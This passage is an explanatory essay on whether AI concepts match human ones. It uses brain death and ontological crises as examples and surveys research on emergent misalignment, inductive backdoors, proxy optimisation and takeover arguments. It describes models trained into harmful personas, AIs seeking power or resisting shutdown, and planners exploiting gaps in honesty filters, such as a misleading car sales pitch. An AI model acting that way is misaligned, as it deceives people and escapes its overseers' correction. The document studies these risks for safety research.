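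To look for such signs in an AI, they train a model that has to reach its answer through a short list of human concepts. They also use a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the same underlying data without telling it what to look for. Let Z be the similarity between two human concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be the similarities of those concepts to one of the extracted features. The three are "frustrated" if

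sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁S₂)

For the traveller, the two distances are negatively related, so Z is negative. Depth is negatively related to each of them, so S₁S₂ is positive, and the signs conflict. The result depends on how similarity is measured. Parisini and colleagues give more weight to differences that affect the AI's answer, especially in cases where the AI is unsure. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat earth, frustration was higher on the round one by this measure, but an ordinary geometric measure showed no significant difference.

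They then tried two real tasks. One was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines from how positive and how negative each headline was. The missing concept was emotional intensity, which rises with both. The other was to tell gulls from terns in photographs from white upperparts and a gull-like shape. The missing concept was solid wing patterns. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the conflict between the other two.

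The evidence from the real tasks is weak. Each comparison rests on ten training runs with overlapping data, and each p-value is 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also chose the missing concepts knowing that they would conflict with the others, so we don't know whether the test would help anyone find a concept they hadn't thought of. Conflicting concepts also don't have to contradict each other. A headline can't easily be very positive and very negative at once, but an intense headline can be either, and all three correlations are accurate.

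The test can also miss a concept that matters. In the simulations, the task was to say whether buried treasure lay within a certain distance. Depth affected the answer on the flat earth too, but it was unrelated to distances along the surface, so it wasn't expected to cause frustration. The test might also miss the kitchen robot's lack of a concept of contamination, if contamination didn't disturb the relations between the robot's other concepts.

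### How people cope with new ontologies

People still cared about their families after learning that matter consists of atoms, which suggests that goals can survive a change of ontology. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI, gives a less reassuring example. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around the house, until a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics. The program crashes because the robot's utility function is written for objects such as coins, and the new model describes only particles.

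Wei Dai thinks that people avoid the robot's fate because they never really replace their everyday model. They still divide the world into themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and use physics only when it helps them predict something. A nurse can therefore learn that her patients consist of atoms without deciding which arrangements of atoms are pain. If he is right, human experience doesn't show that a goal can survive when the concepts that define it are replaced, because we still use our everyday concepts.

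An AI might do the same. The diamond maximiser could keep "carbon atom" as a concept for its goal and use nuclear physics only to make predictions. It would still need to link the two levels, for example with a rule for which nuclei count as carbon, but only for the situations it met. Wei Dai doubts that the human approach will work forever. If people could copy or merge their minds, we could no longer use the everyday concept of a person to decide whom to care about. One of his readers asks what someone who believes in equal votes should do about a person who can copy himself.

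*Ontological crisis*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, uses the loss of religious faith as a clear case of such a crisis. Pärnpuu describes a Christian who stops believing in God but keeps her goal of helping the poor, now for the common good. Wei Dai replies that this is a mild change at most, since the new ontology is just the old one with the number of gods set to zero. The Christian in Pärnpuu's example also decides for herself which goals to keep. That may be fine for her, but the owner of an AI would want some say in which of its goals survived.

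Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* that we should normally keep valuing a thing when we find out what it consists of. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He recommends that they accept that the moving particles are the heat, and value them as they had valued warmth, rather than despair because there is no such thing as heat. He treats this as a default that other considerations can override. If people had treated the heat of a fire and the "heat" of a chilli as one valuable thing, they would have to decide whether to go on valuing both.

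He also distinguishes an intuition from a theory built on a false belief. Someone who thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, and concluded that caloric was what mattered, should go back to her feelings about warmth and start again from there, rather than look for the nearest existing fluid. De Blanc's method couldn't do this, because it has only the utility function and no record of the reasons behind it.

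Yudkowsky presents this as advice about what we ought to do, and doesn't claim every mind will do it. He points out that an agent that has stopped valuing warmth is as consistent as one that values moving particles, so logic alone won't lead a confused agent to value moving particles. He thinks it may be lucky that people can't rewrite their own minds. A person who decides warmth is meaningless still feels it and may change her mind, but an AI that deleted the goal from its own code would have nothing left to make it reconsider.

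## When a concept changes in one domain, does it change in the others?

Most changes to an ontology don't replace the whole world model. Astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 so that Pluto no longer counted as one, but most astrologers still include it in their charts. "Cross-domain concept updating" has no settled technical meaning, but it is a convenient name for whether a change to a concept, learned in one domain, spreads to other domains that use the concept.

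### How brain death spread

Before the 1950s, breathing, heartbeat and brain function nearly always stopped for good within minutes of one another, so doctors rarely had to ask which of them determined death. Then mechanical ventilators began to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors should treat such patients as dead. It gave two practical reasons: the patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and an outdated definition of death could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants.

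American law gradually followed. Kansas passed the first statute in 1970, and a model law of 1981 says that people are dead if they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. The change then affected legal questions that had little to do with neurology. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a murder conviction even though doctors had taken the brain-dead victim off a ventilator. In Texas in 2013, a hospital kept Marlise Muñoz on a ventilator after her brain had stopped working, because she was pregnant and state law forbade withdrawing life-sustaining treatment from a pregnant patient. Two months later a judge ruled that the law did not apply to someone who was already dead and ordered the hospital to stop.

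Transplant surgeons kept their rule against taking vital organs from the living, but it now allowed them to remove a beating heart. Many people who worked with donors, however, hadn't fully adopted the new concept of death. Youngner and colleagues surveyed 195 doctors and nurses in 1989 and found that most did not apply one concept consistently.

Elsewhere, people limited the change on purpose. Under a 1997 Japanese law, brain death counted as death only if the patient had agreed in writing to donate organs, so one patient could be legally dead while another in the same physical condition was legally alive. Japan relaxed this rule in 2009. Pope John Paul II accepted brain-based criteria in 2000, while Orthodox rabbis remain divided. New Jersey doesn't let doctors use these criteria when that would violate the patient's religious beliefs. When doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi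 McMath dead in December 2013, her family moved her to New Jersey, where she was legally alive until June 2018. Each state issued a death certificate for her, with dates more than four years apart.

### The same lesson, different conclusions

An AI that handles paperwork for hospitals in several countries might learn from neurologists that a patient with no brain function is dead. It might then continue to apply the Texas pregnancy law to Muñoz, failing to carry the change over where people do. In Japan in 2000, it might have applied the change where people didn't, by closing the file of a brain-dead patient who had never agreed to donate organs.

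The AI and the people might also extend the change in different directions. The AI might decide that brain death counts as death because the patient will never be conscious again. It would then also issue death certificates for patients in a permanent vegetative state, who breathe without a machine but show no awareness. Some philosophers have argued that these patients are dead, but the law has not adopted that view.

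Such a difference can stay hidden until the AIs are taught something new. Suppose that three AIs learned the word "dead" in 1940. The first took it to mean that the heart and lungs have permanently stopped, the second that the body no longer works as a whole, and the third that the mind is permanently gone. They agree about every patient anyone has seen. Then all three learn that a ventilated patient whose brain has permanently stopped working is dead. The first AI records an exception for people on ventilators. The second concludes that the body needs the brain to work as a whole, and the third starts to count vegetative patients as dead.

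So an AI could pass every test of its current concepts and still act incorrectly after learning something new. To keep acting correctly, it must be sufficiently similar to us in how it revises its concepts, as well as in where their boundaries lie now.

Requiring an AI's concepts to change when ours do adds something to the demand that they apply to the same things in every possible case, because lessons can overturn old answers. If somebody had described a warm patient with a beating heart to doctors in 1940, most would presumably have called him alive. An AI that matched those doctors on every possible case would have given the wrong answer in 1970, unless its concept had changed when theirs did.

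### Why a record of agreement isn't enough

Even if an AI has revised its concepts as we did through many revisions, that record isn't enough to trust it to do the same next time. Similarly, Goodman's word "grue" fits every emerald examined so far as well as "green" does, but the two words imply different colors for emeralds first examined later.

Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make the word suspicious, because whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. The word "bleen" applies to things that are blue and examined before the date, or green and not examined before it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date.

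The same strategy works for revisions. Suppose an AI revises its concepts as people would, but only when people can check the result. Like the human simulator in the story of the vault, it would have a perfect record until it met a case nobody could check.

Goodman thought we project "green" and not "grue" onto new cases because "green" is entrenched, meaning people have successfully projected it many times before. That may explain why people who share a language tend to agree, but an AI has its own history of projection, which is its training. Mathematics doesn't settle how an AI will extend its concepts either. Ilievski and colleagues report that the main mathematical theories of learning deal mostly with forming concepts from examples, and less with extending them to new situations or adapting them to a different context by analogy. They also report that no general guarantee exists for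 cases unlike the training data, so we have to teach real systems something and see what else changes.

### Lessons that spread too little

Much of the early evidence comes from knowledge editing, in which engineers change one fact that a language model has learned, often by directly altering some of its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues checked whether related facts changed too. For example, if an engineer teaches a model that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, the model should also conclude that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. They built a test from 5,000 such edits and found that the leading editing methods failed to change related facts consistently, and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

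The models in that study are now old, and later methods spread a change further. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models used a new fact in related contexts, such as rough numerical estimates several steps removed from it, and whether they kept to it when challenged. Prompting and direct edits both produced shallow beliefs. Training on many generated documents that took the fact for granted often produced beliefs that behaved like ordinary knowledge, except when the fact contradicted something basic about the world.

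Facts about families are an easy case, because anyone who knows what "son" and "brother" mean can work out the consequences. The Texas hospital couldn't have decided by logic alone whether "patient" includes someone who is brain-dead. A model could therefore get a perfect score on tests of family facts and still revise a concept differently than people do.

### Lessons that spread too far

In 2025, Betley and colleagues accidentally discovered a stranger kind of spread while training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a request for code with insecure code and didn't mention the security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers in conversations unrelated to code, including praise for dictators and suggestions of crimes. They called this **emergent misalignment**. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona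 Subspace*, notes that the rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, but 6% on 48 they had registered in advance.

They also trained a model on the same kind of code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security course. Most of the harmful behaviour disappeared, so the flaws alone can't explain the spread, and the apparent reason for writing them also mattered.

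The effect also appears in some newer models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They then asked the eight selected questions and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
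| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so part of their decline came from the extra training itself.

Training on harmless data can also change how a model behaves in other domains. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. In other conversations, the model then acted as if it were in the nineteenth century, and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. None of the facts was harmful or identified him by itself, but the model adopted Hitler's persona and became harmful in general.

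A person might make some of the same inferences. If we found that a programmer had been hiding security flaws in his clients' code, we would trust him less about other things, and if a letter were full of old bird names, we might guess that it was old. Unusually, the model also applies the conclusion to itself, whereas a person whose boss asked her to use old bird names would still know about telephones.

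### Is a bad character responsible?

A popular explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from their training text. When a model trains on code with hidden flaws, it becomes more likely to play the sort of character who would write such code. The model uses its concept of that character in every conversation, so the change appears everywhere. Nadaf contrasts this with the possibility that the spread is just a by-product of training, because some changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

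To test these explanations, Nadaf started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had had no harmful training. He had it read the same answers twice, telling it once that the speaker was reckless and once that the speaker was careful. The difference in its internal activity showed how it represented the speaker, and this difference was similar for four unrelated subjects. He then trained the model on bad advice, after which 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful. When he continually removed that part of its activity during training, none were harmful, while removing a random part of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the reckless pattern to the original model, without any training, made as many as 45.4% of its answers harmful.

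This is good evidence that a representation the model already had can carry the change. But the removal also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice on the original subject, so it may have prevented the model from representing bad characters at all. When Nadaf waited until after training to remove the pattern, harmful answers fell by only about a third. Nadaf also did not reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues had found, since his model's harmful answers were no more common after training on insecure code than after training on the educational version.

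*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in four other models. Harmful training strengthened features associated with deception, manipulation and sarcasm. When the researchers directly strengthened single features in a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its answers became harmful. They also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes the spread to character, though it acknowledges that its evidence from inside the models is only correlational.

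Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil character. They argue that a harmful lesson spreads to whatever the model already represented as similar to the training examples. For each question q, they calculated a distance in the original model,

d(q) = 1 − cos(h(q), μ)

where h(q) is the model's internal activity on the question, μ is its average activity on the training examples, and cos is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Using 822 questions and 12 combinations of model and training data, they found an average correlation of −0.73 between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers after training. The models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data. Before training, the correlation was only −0.07.

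The relationship is probably looser for single questions than −0.73 suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. But their other experiments also show that the details of the training data matter. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, harmful answers fell by about half on average. They also found a direction in the activity of a model trained on insecure code that seemed to represent misalignment, and removed that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice. This should have reduced harmful answers if both models had learned the same evil character, but they rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

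They also compared the trained models with models they had only told to be evil. This instruction should make a model harmful regardless of how close a question is to any training data, and on average it did, but results varied widely between models. In Olmo, one of the four models, the correlation was −0.66 when the model was told to be evil and −0.65 when it was trained on insecure code, so the comparison doesn't distinguish the two explanations for that model.

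The two explanations may be compatible. A model could have a concept of a bad character that it applies more readily to questions like those it was trained on. This would also fit Nadaf's results, in which the three trained models that moved in nearly the same direction had all been trained on bad advice. Li and colleagues likewise found close agreement between models trained on advice, but little between those and models trained on code.

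Costa and Vicente suggest that the training may also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire while playing each of 100 characters. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose either end of the scale 73% of the time, up from 19%. After training on secure code, it did so 48% of the time, so harmful content explains only part of the change.

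The bad character isn't always consistent either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the versions that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, but others described themselves as aligned, so training had changed their behavior without changing their self-description. This is a reason to be careful about treating emergent misalignment as a change in concepts. A model might still classify a harmful answer as harmful and give it anyway, which would be a change in its goals.

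Li and colleagues' results are useful either way. If a lesson spreads along similarities that the model already represents, engineers can measure those similarities before training and roughly predict where it will spread. A test of the concepts' present boundaries would miss these similarities, because two models could label every question correctly today and still group the questions differently. The same training would then change their behavior on different questions.

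### Carlsmith's case for human-like philosophy

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, describes extending a concept to unfamiliar cases as one of the main things philosophers do. They propose a general account of a concept such as knowledge, test it on odd cases, and revise the account or their judgements about the cases until the two agree. Carlsmith argues that AI systems will have to do much of this work because they will face decisions unlike any that people have made.

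There may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts, but we still care how an AI extends them. Carlsmith's example is whether our existing moral practices allow medical experiments on pigs. He therefore wants AI systems to reason in ways that people would endorse on reflection. He expects advanced systems to eventually be able to do this, and is more concerned about whether they will be disposed to.

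An AI can often ask us, but Carlsmith thinks this may fail for manipulation. Suppose an AI has to determine whether some way of persuading people is manipulative. It can predict that we will say yes if it describes the case one way and no if it describes it another way. To choose a description, it must already decide what counts as manipulation. The case may also be too complicated for anyone to understand, or there may be no time to ask.

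He doesn't think the match has to be exact. An AI with a slightly different concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", might still be honest in every case that matters. Most philosophical mistakes are survivable, and an AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to know that it shouldn't kill everyone. He expects the demands on an AI to be highest when a case is both subtle and important, as with manipulation.

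Brain death supports part of this argument. The Harvard committee had to decide what to do with the concept of death when its usual signs no longer occurred together, and further measurements of the patients would not have settled the question. But people still disagreed after careful reflection. New Jersey made a legal exception to accommodate the disagreement, and an AI that had worked out the best philosophical account of death would still have been wrong to impose it on Jahi McMath's family. Carlsmith accepts that people may endorse different extensions, and compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow to that of whose values it should have. An AI would therefore also need to know when a question is for a family, a court or a parliament to decide.

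Carlsmith mostly describes an AI that meets a hard case and thinks about it, but in emergent misalignment, models trained on insecure code changed without any deliberation that we know of. An AI could reason well about its current concepts, and its next round of training could still change them in ways that neither it nor anyone else had considered. Carlsmith's proposals partly cover this problem, since he also recommends experiments on how AI systems generalise.

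### Growing a concept from a seed

We might give an AI a small starting point from which it would grow the same concept we have, instead of teaching it to reason about concepts as we do. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) develops this idea mathematically. If someone outlines a cat in the first frame of a video, the outline is a seed that lets a viewer follow the cat through the rest. Hu argues that two agents can align a concept with little communication by passing on such a seed, as long as they grow it by the same procedure and have similar experience. Explaining "horse" may take one word if the listener has seen horses, but it takes many if they haven't.

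Hu measures the information in anything by its Kolmogorov complexity K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose a concept divides an agent's experience I into two parts, A and B, such as everything about cats and everything else. The agent must be able to recover the whole from the two parts, and either part from the whole and the other part. The cost of the division is its **excess information**:

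Δ = K(A) + K(B) − K(I)

Describing the parts separately wastes few bits when they have little in common. When something new turns up, it goes, roughly speaking, to whichever of the two concepts helps to describe it in fewer bits, so the boundaries can move as experience grows.

Hu proves that the seeds for the two parts must together contain at least Δ bits, apart from a small correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whole experience takes 1,000 bits to describe. If "cats" takes 300 bits and the rest takes 720, Δ is 20, so the theorem allows very short seeds. If a concept such as "cats on weekdays and dogs at weekends" divides the same experience into parts of 550 and 800 bits, its seeds need at least 350 bits in total. A short seed therefore can't pick out a wasteful division, but the theorem doesn't show that every economical division has a short seed.

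Hu's proposal describes precisely how two agents could revise a concept in step, but he reports no experiments. K is not computable in general, so he suggests replacing it with the number of bits a language model needs to encode a text.

Grue is also a problem for Hu's procedure, which prefers short descriptions, because the length of a description depends on the programming language. In a language built around "grue" and "bleen", "green" would take longer to describe. Changing the language alters this length by at most a constant, which hardly matters for a huge body of data but can decide between two short hypotheses. Hu proposes a public server where everyone uses the same reference machine and can reproduce or challenge any concept. This would help, but the agents would then need similar languages and learning procedures instead of similar concepts.

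A harder test is whether the procedure would have revised "dead" as people did. A ventilated patient with no brain function has warm skin and a pulse, and his wounds heal. Almost any detailed description of him would be shorter given a description of living people than given a description of corpses, so Hu's competition would probably have classified him as living in 1968. Once hospitals had produced years of death certificates and organ donations for such patients, calling them dead might have become the shorter description. But by then the AI would have been learning the revision from people's records rather than deriving it from the seed.

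The committee's reasons concerned families, hospitals and organs, and had little to do with how briefly anyone could describe the patient. Hu's server would let anyone challenge a concept, but a challenge would succeed only if it shortened the description, so Jahi McMath's family could not have won one by appealing to their faith.

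## Must a more powerful AI have concepts closer to ours?

A food inspector with an odd concept of spoilage can do more damage than a child with the same concept, so it seems that the more an AI can do, the closer its concepts must be to ours. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares defend an extreme version of this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) that a powerful AI could be safe with rather alien concepts, as long as we don't ask it to optimise the world.

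### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Carlsmith reconstructs the book's core argument roughly as follows:

1. Current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange, alien drives that happened to lead to highly rewarded behaviour in training.
2. The world that such an AI would most want is one that people would consider almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people, could take over the world and reshape it to suit those drives.
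4. So if people build superintelligent AI with current methods, it will take over and create an almost worthless world.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim about alien drives with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had many children, but the desires those ancestors acquired were for sex and rich food. These desires led to children in the conditions of the time. Once people had condoms and ice cream, they could satisfy the same desires without having children.

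The claim about a worthless world comes from Yudkowsky's older thesis that human value is fragile. He argued that we could lose nearly everything of worth by leaving out a single thing we care about. For example, an AI that shared all our values except avoiding boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book relies less on near misses of this kind. He now expects an AI to get parts of its goal roughly right in training, but he expects the outcome that best satisfies that goal outside training to be very different from what its makers hoped for.

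Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would have a reason to take over, because they expect at least one of its many drives to be open-ended. The AI could then always satisfy that drive slightly better with a little more matter and energy.

The argument is about motivations as well as concepts. Carlsmith calls a motivation human-like if it is built from human concepts, so an AI's motivation to turn the world into paperclips would count as human-like if the AI meant the same thing by "paperclip" as we do. But the argument implies that even a small difference in concepts would make a powerful AI dangerous.

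### Why a hard search finds the differences

Suppose the kitchen robot's owner asks it to buy the freshest food it can find. The robot's concept of fresh food is food that gives off no compounds of decay. In the corner shop, it picks crisp lettuce over wilted, and she is pleased. If it can order anything on the internet, it may fill the fridge with bags of sugar. Its concept hasn't changed, but it now has more options, and the highest-scoring ones are no longer things she would call fresh.

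In an earlier essay, Carlsmith describes the general form of this problem, which researchers call "extremal Goodhart". (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Two similar concepts may agree closely over a narrow range of options but not over the much wider range that a hard search covers. When they don't agree, a top score on one is little evidence of a high score on the other.

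Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose an AI's concept of a good plan agrees with ours on 999 plans in every 1,000. The remaining plan is disastrous, but the AI gives it a higher score than any other. The AI considers n plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score, so the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Plans considered | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
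| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

The concept is equally accurate in every row. However, the result depends on the direction of the error. A longer search would do little harm if the AI gave the disastrous plans average scores, or gave some good plans low scores.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that an AI can agree with people about almost every outcome and still aim for a disaster. In their example, an AI controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The AI could agree exactly about the first three but value the crash at 1, and so aim for it. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so with ten switches an AI could agree with us about 1,023 of 1,024 settings and still aim for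 a crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, only complete agreement rules out such a disaster. They also prove that when outcomes vary continuously, an AI's values can be as close to ours as we like almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst outcome.

These theorems show that such an AI is possible, but not that anyone is likely to build one. Cross and colleagues call the spike in their own proof unnatural, and they note that trained models seem to learn simple functions more readily. It would therefore be strange for training to produce a spike exactly on the worst outcome. The robot's preference for sugar is a more worrying kind of error because it follows from a simple concept.

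The fragility argument may also be too broad. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with an endlessly repeated perfect experience, so by Yudkowsky's standard some people would ruin the future for others. The argument as usually stated leaves open Kokotajlo's question of how much difference is too much.

### When an AI lacks one of our concepts

An AI can't pursue something its ontology leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens to the things an AI's goal omits. They describe the world by L attributes and assume that people always want more of each. Resources are limited, so the AI can reach a state s only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C rises with every attribute. The AI's goal, called a proxy, counts only some of the attributes, and the AI keeps increasing the proxy's value as far as it can.

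If the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and spend the resources it saved on an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the AI wouldn't have settled yet. The AI doesn't have to be hostile to the omitted attribute, or even able to represent it.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. People value ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. Suppose, to add some numbers, that these two start at 3 and the other two at 5, and that the system takes resources from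 diversity and well-being only when it has no spare ones left:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first everyone benefits, because the system is using spare resources. Then it starts to sacrifice things the proxy doesn't measure. The last step raises the proxy by 1% and lowers the total value by 12%. Someone judging the system by its early results would have wanted it to continue.

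Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the total value will drop below any level we name if two conditions hold. Some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and if we keep changing the world in any one direction, we must eventually either run out of resources or fall below any given level of value.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) shows how much that last condition matters with a smaller example. Two attributes, x and y, have a total value of x + y. Resources are limited so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only x. If y can't go below 0, the AI ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a total of about 4.25. If y can fall as low as −100, the AI gives up 100 units of y to raise x by 0.07, to 4.32, and the total drops to about −96.

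With the floor at 0, the proxy can even help. An AI that starts with both attributes at 3 lowers the total from 6 to 4.25, but one that starts with both at 2 raises it from 4 to 4.25. Neth also objects that the theorem doesn't apply when there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly do harm there too. So a missing concept isn't always catastrophic. A robot with no concept of contamination can do far more damage than one with no concept of a garnish, because illness can be much worse for its owner than an unattractive dinner.

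Supplying the missing concept may not be enough either. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant AI whose goals include both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it trades one for the other at a different rate than the owners would, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely.

One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the AI to leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But to hold well-being constant, the AI would have to detect changes in it, which is hard if it has no concept of well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this remedy will be difficult to apply to a large and unknown set of attributes.

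The other remedy is for people to keep revising the goal. At each point they tell the AI to pursue whichever attributes add the most value for the resources they use, which they can calculate as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where U is the total value. In the recommendation example this equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 1/6 for revenue and engagement and 1/10 for diversity and well-being, so it makes sense to pursue revenue and engagement. When all four reach 5, the figures are equal and people should tell the system to stop. An AI with an incomplete set of concepts can therefore do good, if people who have the missing ones direct it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell guarantee this only for an AI that doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. It also has to let people change its goal.

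### Carlsmith's case for tolerating alien concepts

Carlsmith isn't sure AI drives will be so alien. Natural selection couldn't give our ancestors a desire for reproductive fitness, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human text before engineers train them to be honest and helpful, so the training can use those concepts. Still, he finds it plausible that the drives will be strange. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world if it optimised for them extremely hard.

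Yudkowsky distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, which wants exactly what we would want on reflection and needs no further human input, from a "corrigible" one, which has imperfect goals but accepts correction and shutdown. A sovereign AI would need extraordinarily precise values, but Joe Carlsmith's main objection is that we don't need to build one. He thinks we should aim for AIs that follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. In a December 2025 talk, he suggested that such an AI could act as a conscientious objector, refusing to take part in something wrong but not stopping people from retraining it.

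If we only need an AI of this kind, alien concepts are not enough to show that catastrophe will follow. They imply that the AI will behave oddly on some inputs, but a catastrophe requires it to seek power in response to inputs it actually receives. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers. Someone can alter a photograph of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, although people still see a gorilla. The classifier clearly doesn't see as we do, but it can still recognise cats in photographs unlike those it learned from.

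Carlsmith also thinks that good behaviour in today's models is some evidence that alignment is easier than many people feared. Many people treated Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft released in 2023, as evidence that alignment is hard, so by the same logic the lack of more Sydneys is evidence that it is easier. One of his readers replied that neither fact changed Yudkowsky and Soares's views much. They would expect good behaviour now anyway, because an AI that cared only about reward would behave well for as long as people could control it. This is a fair reply, but it also means that the present record gives little support to either side about AIs that could escape control.

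### Filters and targets

An AI can use the concept of honesty as a target, by looking for the most honest action possible, or as a filter, by rejecting dishonest actions and choosing among the rest on other grounds. Carlsmith thinks a filter can work with a less precise concept. He compares recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with producing the most catlike image possible. Only the second task involves searching for whatever scores highest, so it is more likely to expose flaws in the concept of a cat.

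Suppose the AI with "schmonesty" in place of honesty rejects every action that isn't schmonest. It is harder to predict than an honest AI, but we have no more reason to expect it to lie in a given new situation than we would with an honest person who disagrees with us about far-fetched cases. Even if it searched for the most schmonest action, the result might be strange without involving a grab for power. By contrast, an AI trying to bring about a distant outcome would nearly always benefit from more power, whatever the outcome is.

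After the talk, a listener objected that image classifiers are a misleading comparison because they don't search. More capable AIs may compare many possible actions, and that could lead them to the cases where their concepts go wrong. Carlsmith agreed that this was a good place to look for problems. He hoped that search would affect a filter less, since the AI isn't trying to maximise anything about the filter.

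The difficulty is that the AI is usually trying to maximise something else. Suppose it has to sell a used car for as much as possible. Honesty forbids giving the buyer a false belief, while schmonesty forbids only false sentences. If the AI tries a few ordinary sales pitches, both concepts may rule out the same ones. If it tests 10,000 and filters them for schmonesty, the most profitable one left may well contain only true sentences and still leave the buyer wrongly certain that the car has never crashed. This can happen without the AI intending to get around its filter, because misleading pitches sell better, so a search for the highest price favours pitches that schmonesty allows and honesty forbids.

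Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. When we forbid one harmful strategy, a capable planner finds a similar one that we didn't forbid. Such gaps can exist in systems that perform superbly in ordinary use. In 2022, researchers found a predictable series of moves that made KataGo, a Go program that was one of the best players in the world, blunder in a way that even amateurs wouldn't. According to *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, a supplement to the book, engineers still couldn't make it robust to such attacks two years later. This partly supports Carlsmith, because KataGo played extremely well against opponents who weren't looking for its blind spot. But a planner searching for ways to make money is more like the researchers than like an ordinary opponent.

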